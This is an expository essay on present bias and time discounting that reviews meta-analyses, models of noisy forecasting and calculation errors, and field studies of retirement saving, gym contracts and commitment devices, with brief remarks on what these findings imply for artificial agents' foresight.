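Imai and colleagues pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In all the experiments, people divided a budget of money or work between two dates, as they did in Augenblick and colleagues' study. The pooled β was about 0.95, but that average combines quite different results for money and work. The table gives the main estimate for each, followed by three attempts to correct it for selective publication.

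| Reward | Pooled β | Corrected for chances of publication | Most precise studies only | Extrapolated to a perfectly precise study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Money | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Work | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The corrections are necessary because researchers expect to find present bias, and a study that finds none may go unpublished. If that happens often, the small, imprecise studies that are published will tend to show a strong bias, since a weak one wouldn't have stood out from the noise. Imai and colleagues found this pattern, most clearly in the work experiments. They corrected for it by extrapolation, fitting a straight line that relates each estimate to its standard error and taking the β it predicts at a standard error of zero. For work, that β was 0.993, which would mean practically no present bias.

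That result depends heavily on fitting a straight line. When Imai and colleagues used the square of the standard error instead, β for work was 0.93. They settle on 0.90 to 0.93 and note that no correction method is best for every dataset. Their 24 estimates for work, from nine studies, are too few to show which method is right.

Some experiments with a different design found a stronger bias. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, asked 100 people over seven weeks how much transcription they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, and β was 0.83. In a three-day online experiment, Cerrone and colleagues estimated β at 0.70 to 0.79 for work and 0.95 to 1.09 for money. Across the work experiments, β is probably about 0.9, possibly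 closer to 0.8, though selective publication may have exaggerated the bias.

The results for money may be weak partly because the "immediate" payment came too late. *How Soon is Now?*, a study of money choices in Kenya, objects that many careful experiments delayed this payment slightly to make it as much trouble to collect as the later one. The pooled data give this some support. In most of the comparisons that Imai and colleagues ran, β was 0.03 to 0.05 lower when people had the money by the end of the session than when it arrived later that day. They also cite an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours greatly reduced present bias. But the participants in *Working Over Time* got cash on the spot, and their β for money was still close to 1.

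A β of 0.9 is a small bias in any single choice. The agent in the earlier example, with β at 0.7, took 100 immediately and gave up 120 next period. At 0.9, the 120 counts for 108 and the agent waits for it. Present bias of this size reverses a preference only when the later reward is less than about 11% larger than the immediate one. Many small postponements could still add up to harm, but a person with this bias is far from indifferent to the future. In *Working Over Time*, people who were about to spend up to 45 minutes on Greek letters still did almost half of the work that day.

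People also differed widely around the average. In that experiment, the individual estimates of β for work had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 0.20. About 56% of participants were present-biased, and 29% had the opposite bias, doing more on the day than they had planned. Among the 80 people in the online experiment, 47 were present-biased about work. For money, the split was 41 to 39, which is what we would expect by chance. Some of the spread must be noise, because each person's β is estimated from a few dozen choices at most, and one tired evening can change it a lot. Even so, these experiments don't support the claim that nearly everyone is present-biased.

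### Predicting one's own choices

The work experiments can also measure how well people foresee their own present bias, which separates naive from sophisticated agents. Researchers need three numbers from each person: how much work they would like to do on a later day, how much they predict they will choose that day, and how much they then choose. If someone would like to do 40 tasks on Thursday, predicts they will choose 39, and then chooses 35, they foresaw one-fifth of the drop.

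Augenblick and Rabin asked for such predictions and found that participants understood little of their own present bias. A version of the abstract of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* on Rabin's Harvard page gives the share they understood as 9–18%. With β at 0.83, this means they predicted their own choices roughly as if β were 0.97 or 0.98. They would have looked almost fully naive in the four Saturdays example.

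In a study by Cerrone and colleagues, participants chose an average of 4.2 fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day. They predicted a difference of 3.1, about three-quarters of the actual one. The gap between prediction and behaviour was not statistically significant in this simple comparison. In the fitted model, participants' predictions implied a β of 0.80 to 0.88, while their choices implied 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means no present bias. Roughly three-quarters of participants were right about the direction of their bias, even if they misjudged its size.

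It isn't clear why the two experiments disagree so much. Cerrone and colleagues criticise the earlier method for assuming that β is the same for money and work. But applying that assumption to their own data made people look more self-aware, so it can't explain why Augenblick and Rabin found so little self-awareness. Augenblick and Rabin also reminded people of their predictions before the final choice, which should have encouraged them to stick to them. The length of the experiments may matter more, since predicting tomorrow's mood in a three-day study is easier than predicting it over several weeks. Cerrone and colleagues also left out the participants with the most erratic choices, and analysed 80 of the 138 people they had recruited. People who answer carelessly may also be worse at predicting themselves.

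These mistakes are about the person's own future choices, and they don't undermine the separation between foresight and motivation at the moment of choosing. A participant who postpones ten rows of Greek letters knows they will have ten rows to copy next week, and has just copied enough to know what the work is like. Augenblick and Rabin did find signs of an error that is more awkward for this argument, projection bias, in which people's present state affects their forecast of what they will want later. A tired participant may overestimate how unpleasant next week's work will be, which would make them less willing to postpone it, so this mistake could hide some present bias.

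People seem to understand present bias better in others than in themselves. In an experiment by Fedyk, which Cerrone and colleagues describe, participants predicted other people's present bias more accurately than their own.

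## Whether apparent impatience is poor forecasting

Poor forecasting could lead to many of the choices that economists attribute to present bias. Someone might care about next year as much as today but respond to it less because they see it less clearly. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed this in 1920, when he wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective" and makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. If he was right, people's impatience comes from weak foresight, and they fail the first condition for a separation between foresight and motivation, which is that they predict the consequence correctly.

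Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, worked out what Pigou's idea implies. One of their examples is a driver who sees a large pothole in the distance, mistakes it for a small one and drives into it. Nobody would conclude that the driver cared less about the impact because it was a few seconds away. Gabaix and Laibson think poor forecasting exists alongside present bias rather than replacing it, and that the two are hard to tell apart.

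### How blurred forecasts imitate discounting

Suppose an agent gives every date equal weight but has to estimate how good each outcome will be. It pictures the outcome and arrives at a figure s, which is the true value u plus a random error. The errors average zero, so the agent is not systematically optimistic or pessimistic. It knows from experience that outcomes of this kind have an average value μ and a variance (a measure of spread) V.

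The agent does best by combining what it pictures with what it already knows. If a friend describes a new restaurant as the best in the country, most of us expect something between that and an ordinary dinner out, and we stay closer to the ordinary dinner if the friend's judgement is erratic. When the errors and the true values both follow a bell curve, and the errors have variance N, the best estimate is

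μ + D(s − μ), where D = 1/(1 + N/V).

With no noise, D is 1 and the agent completely trusts what it pictures. As the noise grows, D falls and the estimate moves towards μ.

Gabaix and Laibson assume that outcomes get harder to picture the further away they are. If each period of delay adds a fresh, independent error with variance n, the noise at delay t is N = nt. Writing r for the ratio n/V gives

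D(t) = 1/(1 + rt).

This is the hyperbolic curve again, but r measures how imprecise the agent's forecasts are, whereas k measured how steeply an agent discounted. With r = 0.1, D is one half at ten periods and one quarter at thirty. If the typical outcome is worth nothing (μ = 0), something worth 20 in ten periods appears, on average, to be worth 10. A researcher who saw only the agent's choices would fit a hyperbola to them and conclude that the agent discounts the future. Gabaix and Laibson call this behavior as-if discounting.

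The shape of the discount curve depends on how forecast errors grow with delay, as Diebold (2017) remarked when the paper first appeared. If people see the present accurately and forecast all later dates with equal noise, the weight they give to outcomes drops once and then stays level, which is the β-δ formula with δ = 1. Even noise with a ninth of the variance of the outcomes gives a β of 0.9, about the figure from the work experiments. Exponential discounting would require noise that grows exponentially with delay, which Gabaix and Laibson regard as far-fetched.

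The agent shrinks its estimates towards the typical outcome rather than towards zero, so distance sometimes raises an estimate that discounting would lower. If μ is 1 and r is 0.1, an outcome worth 3 looks like 2 at a distance of ten periods, but a mild pleasure worth 0.5 looks like 0.75. Gabaix and Laibson argue that μ is often near zero because good and bad events are both common. The pothole example shows how badly this shrinkage can mislead. Suppose that hitting the pothole means a loss of 4 and swerving a loss of 2, that the average loss from potholes is 1 with a variance of 1, and that the noise has a variance of 9. Drivers will then estimate the loss from hitting it at 1.3 on average, which is less than the loss from swerving, so they will stay on course.

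In another version of the model, the future consists of many separate pieces. The agent could predict any piece it thought about, but it considers only some of them, and D is the share it considers. A student choosing a degree might picture the lectures and the friends but not the job at the end. She fails the second condition because she doesn't have that consequence in mind.

### Evidence that people see the future dimly

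If noise causes the discounting, making people's forecasts less noisy should make them more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite several findings that fit this prediction. People with higher scores on intelligence tests discount less, and people who are trying to remember something else while they choose discount more. Monkeys that chose between rewards in an abstract computer task behaved as if they discounted by 10% per second, but they hardly discounted when the task resembled foraging. Liebman and Luttmer (2015) told older American workers how much their state pension would grow if they claimed it later, and labour supply rose by four percentage points over the following year.

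A fixed preference does not easily explain the monkeys' choices, because the delays were similar in both tasks. The pension study shows that some apparent impatience is ignorance, as when the family bought a house by a stream that floods. The evidence on intelligence and distraction is weaker, because tired or distracted people may forecast badly but may also be worse at resisting temptation, and either would lead them to take the earlier reward.

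As-if discounting reverses preferences, as hyperbolic discounting does, because the forecast of the smaller, earlier reward becomes precise first. But unlike a sophisticated present-biased agent, an agent with imprecise forecasts never wants to restrict its later choices. It expects to forecast more accurately next month than it does now, so it has good reason to leave the decision open.

### Rewards that might disappear

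A person can also predict the value of a reward perfectly but still doubt that it will arrive. If the chance of losing it is known and the same every month, its expected value falls by a fixed proportion each month, and the person should discount exponentially. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) considered someone who doesn't know the rate of loss.

Suppose a voucher is equally likely to come from a solid company, which has a 1% chance of failing each month, or a shaky one, which has a 50% chance. Its expected value falls by about a quarter in the first month but by only about 1% in the thirteenth, since any company that lasts a year is almost certainly solid. To get an exact hyperbola, let λ be the rate of loss, so that the reward survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), and let the person's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with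 mean k. The average chance of survival is then

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) accepts this result but points out that it can't explain why people change their minds as a date approaches. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, people choose in February between seven hours of tax forms on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Most would choose 1 April, then want to postpone when the day comes. But someone who was unsure how likely the task was to disappear has by then learned that it probably won't, so they should discount less than before and be even more determined to get it done. Sozou's model therefore explains why people look more patient about distant choices, but predicts the wrong change as the date approaches.

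Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is that rewards sometimes come early. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush that should ripen soon or a blackberry bush that should ripen later but offers more calories. The blackberries are attractive partly because they might ripen ahead of time. Each day they don't, that chance shrinks, and this lowers the value of waiting more than it would for the smaller reward. At some point the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges suited to situations like this, and that the urges mislead us when the dates are fixed.

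Explaining where an urge came from doesn't make it a forecast. A person who has the blackbird's instincts, knows that the tax deadline won't move, and still postpones the forms meets all three conditions. Even if impatience was good forecasting for our ancestors, our own motivation can still fail to follow what we foresee.

### Broken promises and sudden bills

Doubt about whether a reward will arrive can greatly change behaviour. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat a promise's lack of credibility as a source of discounting in addition to any preference for earlier rewards, and show that it too can produce a discount rate that falls as the wait gets longer. In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested how unreliable adults affect children's behaviour in the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two.

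As Smithsonian Magazine's *The Marshmallow Test Gets More Complicated* describes, the 28 children were three to five years old and began with an art project. An experimenter gave them worn crayons or a small sticker and promised something better, but she kept her promises to only half of them. In the marshmallow test that followed, the children who had received what she promised waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and the others waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds, according to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*. Nine of the 14 children in the first group waited the full 15 minutes, compared with one in the second.

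A child who has just learned that an adult breaks promises is being sensible in expecting no later reward and eating the marshmallow now. The sample was small, and the broken promises might also have made the children less patient by upsetting them. But the difference in waiting times is too large for us to infer from waiting time alone how much a child cares about the later reward.

Sudden expenses may explain why poor people often make choices that favour the present. Mitra, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *Present-Focused Behavior as a Rational Adaptation to Precarity*, argue that such expenses ruin long plans. In their simulation, an agent starts with a stock of resources and gains more the longer its plan runs, but loses everything if unexpected expenses use up the stock. When expenses occur 5% of the time, the best plan is the longest available, 1,000 steps, even for an agent that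 starts with little. When they occur 30% of the time, the best length falls to about 570 steps for a well-stocked agent and 270 for a poor one.

People then played a farming game in which some crops paid out sooner than others. Expenses rarely exceeded the budget in some stretches of the game, but did so about a third of the time in others. Players moved towards quicker crops when these shocks became common and back towards slower ones when they became rare. Unpredictable shocks shortened their plans more than predictable ones. The experiment shows that people shorten their plans when they have reason to expect long ones to fail, and lengthen them again when that reason goes away. It can't show how people feel about waiting years, because the delays were turns in a game.

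The risk of dying explains much less of the observed discounting. Mitra and colleagues cite an analysis of 53 countries in which mortality accounted for only 0.13% of it.

### Discounting without any delay

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tried removing time from the problem. Alongside the usual questions about, say, $50 in 12 months, they asked for the value of "$50 shrunk 12 times". Each shrinking took off 4%, and the researchers paid whatever was left, about $31, immediately. The arithmetic resembles exponential discounting, but nobody has to wait, so preferences about time can't affect the answer.

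Five hundred people answered questions about delayed payments and questions about payments that shrank repeatedly without any delay, in random order. In the questions without delay, people undervalued money that shrank only a few times and greatly overvalued money that shrank many times. After 84 shrinkings, $50 is worth less than $2. With real delays, the annual discount rate implied by people's answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. Without delay, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra shrinkings, or 86% as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β-δ formula to the answers without delay, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also a β of 0.85, which would normally be read as present bias even though no payment was delayed.

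People who made larger mistakes in one task also tended to discount in the same way in the other (correlation 0.34). Some of this correlation could come from careless participants who pick a point near the middle of every list. But their answers wouldn't measure time preference either, so this explanation supports Enke and colleagues' conclusion.

In a separate experiment with 645 people and ordinary delays, participants said how sure they were of each valuation and answered two of the questions twice. Among choices that people felt sure of and repeated consistently, impatience fell with delay only a tenth as much as among the rest. Enke and colleagues infer that mistakes cause at least 90% of the fall. This is probably too high for everyone, because people who feel sure of their answers may also have steadier preferences. Choices made without any doubt still gave a β of 0.87, compared with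 0.72 for the others. To test directly whether mistakes cause the fall, the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, such as (6*2/3-3) years, and gave participants 25 seconds. Impatience over short delays increased, and impatience fell more sharply as delays lengthened.

The questions about delayed money were hypothetical in both experiments. This let the researchers tell people to assume that payment was certain and ask about delays of up to seven years, but the answers had no real consequences for the participants. A version with real food-delivery vouchers and delays of up to a year showed the same link between doubt and the hyperbolic pattern.

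These mistakes differ from the ones in Gabaix and Laibson's model. Participants knew exactly how much they would get and when, but made errors when combining the two. Enke and colleagues note that theories based on a blurred view of the future can't explain errors about money that arrives today, unless those theories are reinterpreted. With either kind of mistake, a person's choice is a poor measure of how much weight they give the future.

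### Where poor forecasting falls short

The explanations predict different things:

| Prediction | Noisy forecasts | Unknown risk of loss | Calculation errors | Present bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience is strongest over short delays | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Preferences reverse as the reward draws near | yes | no | no | yes |
| The same pattern appears without a delay | no | no | yes | no |
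| Experience makes people more patient | yes | either way | probably | no |
| People want to restrict their later choices | no | no | only by mistake | yes, if they foresee the bias |

All four explanations predict impatience that is strongest over short delays, so the hyperbolic curve found in choices about money is weak evidence for any of them. The results from choices without delay make calculation errors the most likely main cause of that curve. Such errors also help explain why estimates of β for money depend so much on how researchers ask the question. Imai and colleagues pooled studies in which people divided a budget between earlier and later payments, and found almost no present bias. Lists of choices like those Enke and colleagues used often produce a good deal of apparent present bias.

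Reversals are better evidence of present bias than the shape of the discount curve. Enke and colleagues also moved both payments four to six months into the future, keeping the gap between them the same. This lowered the annual discount rate by about 4 percentage points, as present bias predicts, whereas the equivalent change in the questions without delay raised it. The drop was no larger among people who doubted their answers, so mistakes don't seem to cause it. But it is small compared with the bias that the shape of the curve suggests.

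The work experiments are even harder to explain as poor forecasting. When Augenblick and colleagues' participants chose on the day to transcribe fewer Greek letters, they were answering the same questions as a week earlier, with the same arithmetic, so difficulty with sums should have affected both answers equally. They were also familiar with the work. For someone who knows a task well, the typical outcome μ is already about as unpleasant as the task itself, so shrinking an estimate towards μ changes it very little.

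An experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova suggests the opposite. According to Gabaix and Laibson, participants who had to wait an hour before dividing unpleasant work between that day and a later one chose more patiently than those who decided at once. The hour may have given them time to picture the later work properly, or it may equally have let an impulse fade. Either way, some of the bias about work depends on how much people think.

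The accounts differ most sharply over the wish to restrict one's own later choices, which someone with a pure forecasting problem should never have. Gabaix and Laibson reply that the wish is weak in most experiments and that few people will pay for restrictions, as the work experiments confirmed. But people with naive present bias, who don't foresee their own impatience, wouldn't pay either, so low demand doesn't favour Gabaix and Laibson's model over naive present bias. Enke and colleagues cite evidence that confusion can make people ask for restrictions by accident. In *Working Over Time*, however, the people who chose to be held to their plans were the ones who had postponed the most work, and accidental choices wouldn't produce that pattern. Commitment contracts outside the laboratory offer a stronger test, as do patients who can't imagine the future at all. If people discount the future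 because they see it unclearly, these patients should be extremely impatient.

### What better forecasting would change

If noisy forecasts caused all human impatience, better foresight would be enough to make people care more about distant outcomes. An outcome keeps half its weight at a delay of 1/r, where r is proportional to the noise in the agent's forecasts, so halving the noise doubles that delay.

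In the earlier server example, 2 units of effort bring 20 units of output between days 11 and 30. With r = 1, those 20 units look like about 1 to the agent, and it leaves the server alone. With r = 0.1, they look like nearly 7, and it takes the server, although its goals are the same. If human impatience is also poor forecasting, the human case would count against a lasting separation between foresight and motivation in AI, because developers are trying to improve agents' predictions, and each improvement would remove some of the short-sightedness.

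Better forecasting would not remove present bias about immediate, familiar work, and the human evidence for this bias is also the hardest to explain as poor forecasting. But with a β of about 0.9, the server would still be well worth its cost, and the evidence that people discount much more steeply over long delays comes mostly from the questions about money that calculation errors distort most.

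## Procrastination and commitment devices in everyday life

In everyday life, a plan to do something about a consequence is often the clearest sign that someone has foreseen it. A woman who means to start saving for retirement next month has noticed that she saves too little now. If she still doesn't save next month, it may be that the consequence did little to motivate her when she had to act, but she may also have forgotten, or sincerely expected to start the month after. Studies of savers, gym members and smokers cover longer periods and larger sums than most laboratory experiments, but the researchers know much less about what people were thinking when they chose.

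### Plans to save more

In *Defined Contribution Pensions*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002) compared what employees of an American food company said about their retirement savings with what they did. They used an online survey that 195 employees answered in January 2001 and the pension plan's records from before and after it.

On average, the employees thought they should save 13.9% of their income. About two-thirds said they saved too little, and only one said too much. They seem to have judged their own saving accurately, because those who said "too little" were paying 5.8% into the plan, compared with 9.0% among those who thought they saved about the right amount.

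Out of every 100 employees, 68 said they saved too little, and 24 of those planned to raise their contributions in the next few months. Only 3 of the 24 did so within four months, although most of the 24 had meant to do it within two. The sample was small, so the 3 represents only six or seven people, but even if the true figure were several times higher, most of those who planned an increase would not have made one in that time.

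It is hard to say how many of these employees meet the three conditions. Believing that you save too little is vaguer than predicting how you will live at 75, and Choi and colleagues admit they don't know exactly what people meant when they said they saved too little or intended to save more. Some employees may just have given the respectable answer. *Serenity Now* (Bhargava and Conell-Price, 2019) lists other reasons people save too little, including poor financial knowledge, underestimating compound growth and confusion about how their plan works. Inattention is an even bigger problem, because the survey made employees think about retirement for a few minutes in January, and they may hardly have thought about it again before the end of April.

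Some of the inaction has little to do with how much people value retirement. Choi and colleagues also studied three companies that began enrolling new employees in the pension plan unless they opted out. Six months after joining, 86–96% of these employees were in the plan, compared with 26–43% of those hired earlier, who had to sign up. If the earlier employees had stayed out because they preferred the extra pay, many of the later ones should have opted out. Most employees seem to have done whatever required no effort that day.

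As in the earlier example of a task put off for a hundred days, a small dislike of effort today leads to a long delay only if the person wrongly expects to act tomorrow. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, gives the example of a household with an income of about $61,000 that hasn't joined a pension plan and so misses $5 a day in employer contributions. Suppose that signing up takes an hour, which the household values at $20, and that β is 0.7. Signing up tomorrow then feels like a cost of 0.7 × (20 + 5) = $17.50, which is less than the $20 cost of signing up today, so the household waits. Waiting two days would feel like a cost of 0.7 × (20 + 10) = $21, so a household that foresaw a second postponement would sign up today.

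The low weight on later costs therefore explains a delay of only about one day. To lose $1,825 over a year, the household has to believe every day that it will sign up tomorrow. With a β of 0.9, typical of the laboratory work experiments, it would sign up immediately. The employees who didn't carry out their plans may well have been present-biased, but they probably lost most of those months because they misjudged themselves or forgot.

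### What a gym visit costs

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) used three years of records on 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could pay $12 for a single visit, buy ten visits for $100, or pay a monthly fee of $70 to $85 and come as often as they liked. Those who paid the monthly fee without a subsidy from their employer came 4.4 times a month on average in their first six months. They paid about $17 a visit, and 80% of them would have saved money by paying for each visit. Over a whole membership, they lost about $600 of the $1,400 they spent.

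Overpaying doesn't by itself prove that these members misjudged themselves. A member who knows that she tends to skip the gym might choose the monthly fee deliberately, because she then pays nothing extra for each visit and has one less excuse not to go.

Members' delay in cancelling is more revealing. They had to cancel the monthly contract in person or by letter, and on average they kept paying for 2.3 full months after their last visit, at a cost of $187. A fifth of them paid for at least four months. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long different agents would take to cancel if the effort was equivalent to about $15, varying slightly from day to day, and each day's delay cost $1. A sophisticated agent with a β of 0.8 would cancel after about 5 days, and even one with a β of 0.5 would take less than 15. A naive agent with a β of 0.7 would take more than 60 days, as the members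 did. Within the usual range of β, a low weight on the future can't explain the delay by itself.

The direct evidence about what members expected is weaker. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 people in a Californian shopping centre about their gym visits, and those who used a gym expected to go an average of 9.5 times in the next month. Members in the club records averaged 4.2 visits a month. The two groups were different people, although average attendance in the records varied little by sex or age.

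DellaVigna and Malmendier also point out that people may overestimate their future efficiency, meaning how readily they will get round to things they want to do. They would then overestimate their visits and cancel too late even without a self-control problem. Pressure from sales staff could explain why people chose the monthly contract, but not why they expected to go so often.

Missed visits to the gym are better evidence than wasted fees that people give future benefits low weight. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They asked members how often they would go over the next four weeks if they earned various amounts per visit, from nothing to $12. They also measured how much members would pay for these rewards, gave some members the rewards and recorded how often they went. From these figures, they estimated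 that members valued the long-run benefit of a visit at $9.66 and had a β of 0.55, but predicted their own attendance as if β were 0.84.

These estimates roughly separate the effects of low weight and misjudgement. When a member decides whether to go, the $9.66 benefit counts for only 0.55 × 9.66 = $5.31, so she stays at home whenever going feels like a cost of more than that. In advance, she expected the benefit to count for 0.84 × 9.66 = $8.11. If the cost is $9, she would have liked to go but knew she wouldn't. If the cost is $7, she expected to go and was wrong. Both visits are worth making by her own valuation, and she misses both because she gives the benefit too little weight on the day. Her misjudgement explains why her forecast was wrong in the $7 case and why she might buy the wrong membership.

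The $9.66 is within the range that public health researchers estimate for the benefits of exercise, so members' foresight about their health seems to have been reasonable. But Carrera and colleagues inferred both this figure and β from a model of how members decide. If members overestimated how many free evenings they would have, the estimate of present bias would include some of that optimism. This may be one reason β was so much lower than in the laboratory.

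### Why paying for a restriction is more telling

A commitment device is an arrangement by which people restrict or penalise their own later choices. One example in Laibson's 2018 lecture slides is a promise to three co-authors to pay each of them $1,000 if a draft isn't finished by Friday night. Other examples are deleting a distracting app and using software that blocks websites.

Someone who makes such a promise must think the draft is worth finishing and expect that, without the promise, he would spend Friday doing something else. Otherwise, he would have no reason to risk $3,000.

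Laibson's slides express the disagreement between the earlier and later self as a formula. Suppose that effort e brings a disutility of ½e² on the day and a benefit of e later. From a distance, the best choice maximises e − ½e², giving e = 1. On the day, the benefit counts for only βe, and the best choice becomes e = β. If β is 0.7, a sophisticated agent knows in advance that it will do 70% of the work it wants to, and it would give up something to be held to the full amount. The same would be true of an artificial agent that weighted present and later outcomes this way.

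People also restrict themselves for other reasons. A locked account, for example, keeps money from a spouse or from relatives who ask for loans. Laibson therefore counts only restrictions that bring no such outside benefit. People may also restrict themselves because they are forgetful, although someone who worried only about forgetting would want a reminder rather than a fine. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, apply the idea of commitment to ordinary appointments. But an appointment also reserves a place and helps the patient remember the date, so patients may accept one even if they would expect to go without it.

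### Deadlines, locked accounts and phone limits

In 2002, the psychologists Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published one of the best-known studies of commitment, which they ran with people taking a course at MIT. The participants had three papers to write, and those in one class could choose their own deadlines, with a 1% penalty for each day a paper was late. In that class, 73% set at least one deadline before the last day of term, even though an early deadline didn't earn a better grade and choosing the last day for all three papers would have avoided most of the risk of a penalty.

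A second class, whose teacher set evenly spaced deadlines, got better grades. In a related proofreading experiment, people who set their own deadlines found more errors than those with one final deadline, but fewer than those with evenly spaced ones. People seem to have foreseen that they would put the work off but underestimated by how much. In a later experiment with students, Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman (2020) also found strong demand for self-imposed deadlines. But the deadlines did not increase the share of tasks students completed, so the demand for early deadlines looks more reliable than their effect.

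The economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer some of its customers an account that locked their money until a date or savings goal they chose. It paid the same interest rate as an ordinary account, and about 28% of those customers opened one. After a year, the savings of everyone who was offered the account, including those who declined it, had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of a comparison group. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested present bias were more likely to open the account. This supports the idea that customers wanted to protect their savings from their own impatience, though some may also have wanted to protect them from their families.

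Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered Filipino smokers a harsher contract. Those who signed paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the money went to charity. Only 11% of smokers offered the contract signed it. Smokers who were offered it, including those who declined, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the comparison group, and a similar difference remained in surprise tests after a year. If the offer affected only those who signed, about a quarter of them (3 in 11) stopped smoking because of it.

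This case comes closest to that of the smoker at the start. A smoker who signs knows what cigarettes do and also knows that this knowledge won't stop her, so she adds a loss that will come sooner. But only a minority of smokers signed, and many of those who did failed the test and lost their deposits.

Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) studied data-entry workers in India who were paid a fixed amount for each piece of work. On some days over about a year, the workers could choose a contract that paid the normal rate if they reached a target they had set themselves and half that rate if they didn't. This contract could never pay more than the ordinary one for the same output, but workers chose it 36% of the time. Having the choice raised their output by about 2%.

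These workers also produced more as payday approached, although the pay per piece stayed the same. They knew when they would be paid, and doubt about being paid is unlikely to explain a pattern that repeated every pay period. The workers whose output rose most towards payday were also the most likely to choose the targets, which carried a penalty. Because the rise in output is an independent sign that delayed pay motivated them less, this study is the strongest of the five as evidence that foresight and motivation can separate.

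Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) gave about 2,000 American smartphone users an app for setting daily limits on their own use of other apps. People who had this option spent about 16% less time on social media and similar apps over several weeks. In the researchers' model, self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. A person who loses an hour to her phone feels the loss that evening, whereas lung disease or poverty in old age comes years later. The study therefore shows that people want to control their later selves, but it is weaker evidence of how they weigh distant outcomes.

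### Why so few people pay

Carrera and colleagues list 33 studies that offered people a commitment. For contracts with a penalty, take-up averages 47% when people stand to lose money the researchers gave them, and 22% when they stand to lose their own. Laibson says that people rarely pay much for a restriction, as happened in the experiment with Greek letters when commitment cost 25 cents, and that businesses rarely sell commitment unless behavioural economists or their students are involved. For example, two economists and one of their students founded stickK, a website where people sign contracts with themselves.

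Small losses partly explain this lack of demand, which seems surprising if many people are present-biased and know it. In the effort example from Laibson's slides, the agent could achieve a net benefit of ½, but without commitment it achieves only β − ½β², which is lower by ½(1 − β)². This loss is a fraction (1 − β)² of the achievable benefit. It is 9% when β is 0.7 but only 1% when β is 0.9, and hardly anyone would go to much trouble to recover 1%.

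Commitment also removes the freedom to wait for a better day. In his 2015 article, Laibson considers a task that takes about an hour. The cost of doing it is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $40, depending on how busy the person is that day, and each day's delay costs another $5. With a β of 0.7, a sophisticated person who commits to doing the task tomorrow expects a cost of $20. If she doesn't commit, his model implies that she will do it on the first day when it costs less than about $14.70. On average, that takes nearly three days and costs her about $16, including the delay, so she is better off without the commitment. A person with no present bias would pay about $15, so present bias costs her around a dollar.

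A fee, or the trouble of setting up a contract, removes most of the remaining demand for commitment. Laibson finds that at a price of $5, a sophisticated person would commit in only a few cases. A partly naive person, whose β is 0.7 but who expects it to be 0.85, sees even less reason to commit. For a task whose cost hardly varies, a price of $3.53 puts them off completely.

Low demand is therefore weak evidence against present bias, because the theory predicts it in many ordinary situations. But if commitment appeals to present-biased people only in special cases, high take-up is harder to explain. Carrera and colleagues calculate an example in which a visit to the gym is not worth the effort at least 20% of the time. Nobody who expects their β to be 0.8 or more should want any commitment contract in that case, yet such contracts are popular in many experiments.

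Some people who do commit also choose badly. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) studied bank customers who chose both a savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. The offer raised savings considerably on average, but 55% of those who signed up broke their plan and lost money. John suggests they chose penalties too small to overcome their impatience. Customers who showed signs of understanding their present bias signed up less often, chose larger penalties and broke their plans less often.

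A customer who pays the penalty foresaw that she would be tempted to stop saving and recently agreed to be penalized if she did, but she stopped anyway. John's explanation implies that she expected her future savings to matter more to her than they did when each payment was due, so she misjudged her own motivation rather than the value of saving.

### Contracts to exercise more and to exercise less

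Carrera and colleagues found a more serious problem with using take-up as evidence. They offered gym members a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The conditional option can't pay more, so choosing it looks like a deliberate commitment. It was chosen by 64% of members when the threshold was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

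The members also chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% took these contracts. Nearly half of the people who accepted a contract to go at least a certain number of times also accepted one to go fewer times than that. Someone who exercises when they should be working might have a good reason to commit to going less, but no plan for self-improvement requires both contracts.

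One explanation is that people find these offers hard to evaluate and make mistakes. A few mistakes can make an unpopular contract look much more popular than it is. If only 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, 14% will take it. Another explanation is that some people like to say yes, or assume that researchers wouldn't offer them anything useless.

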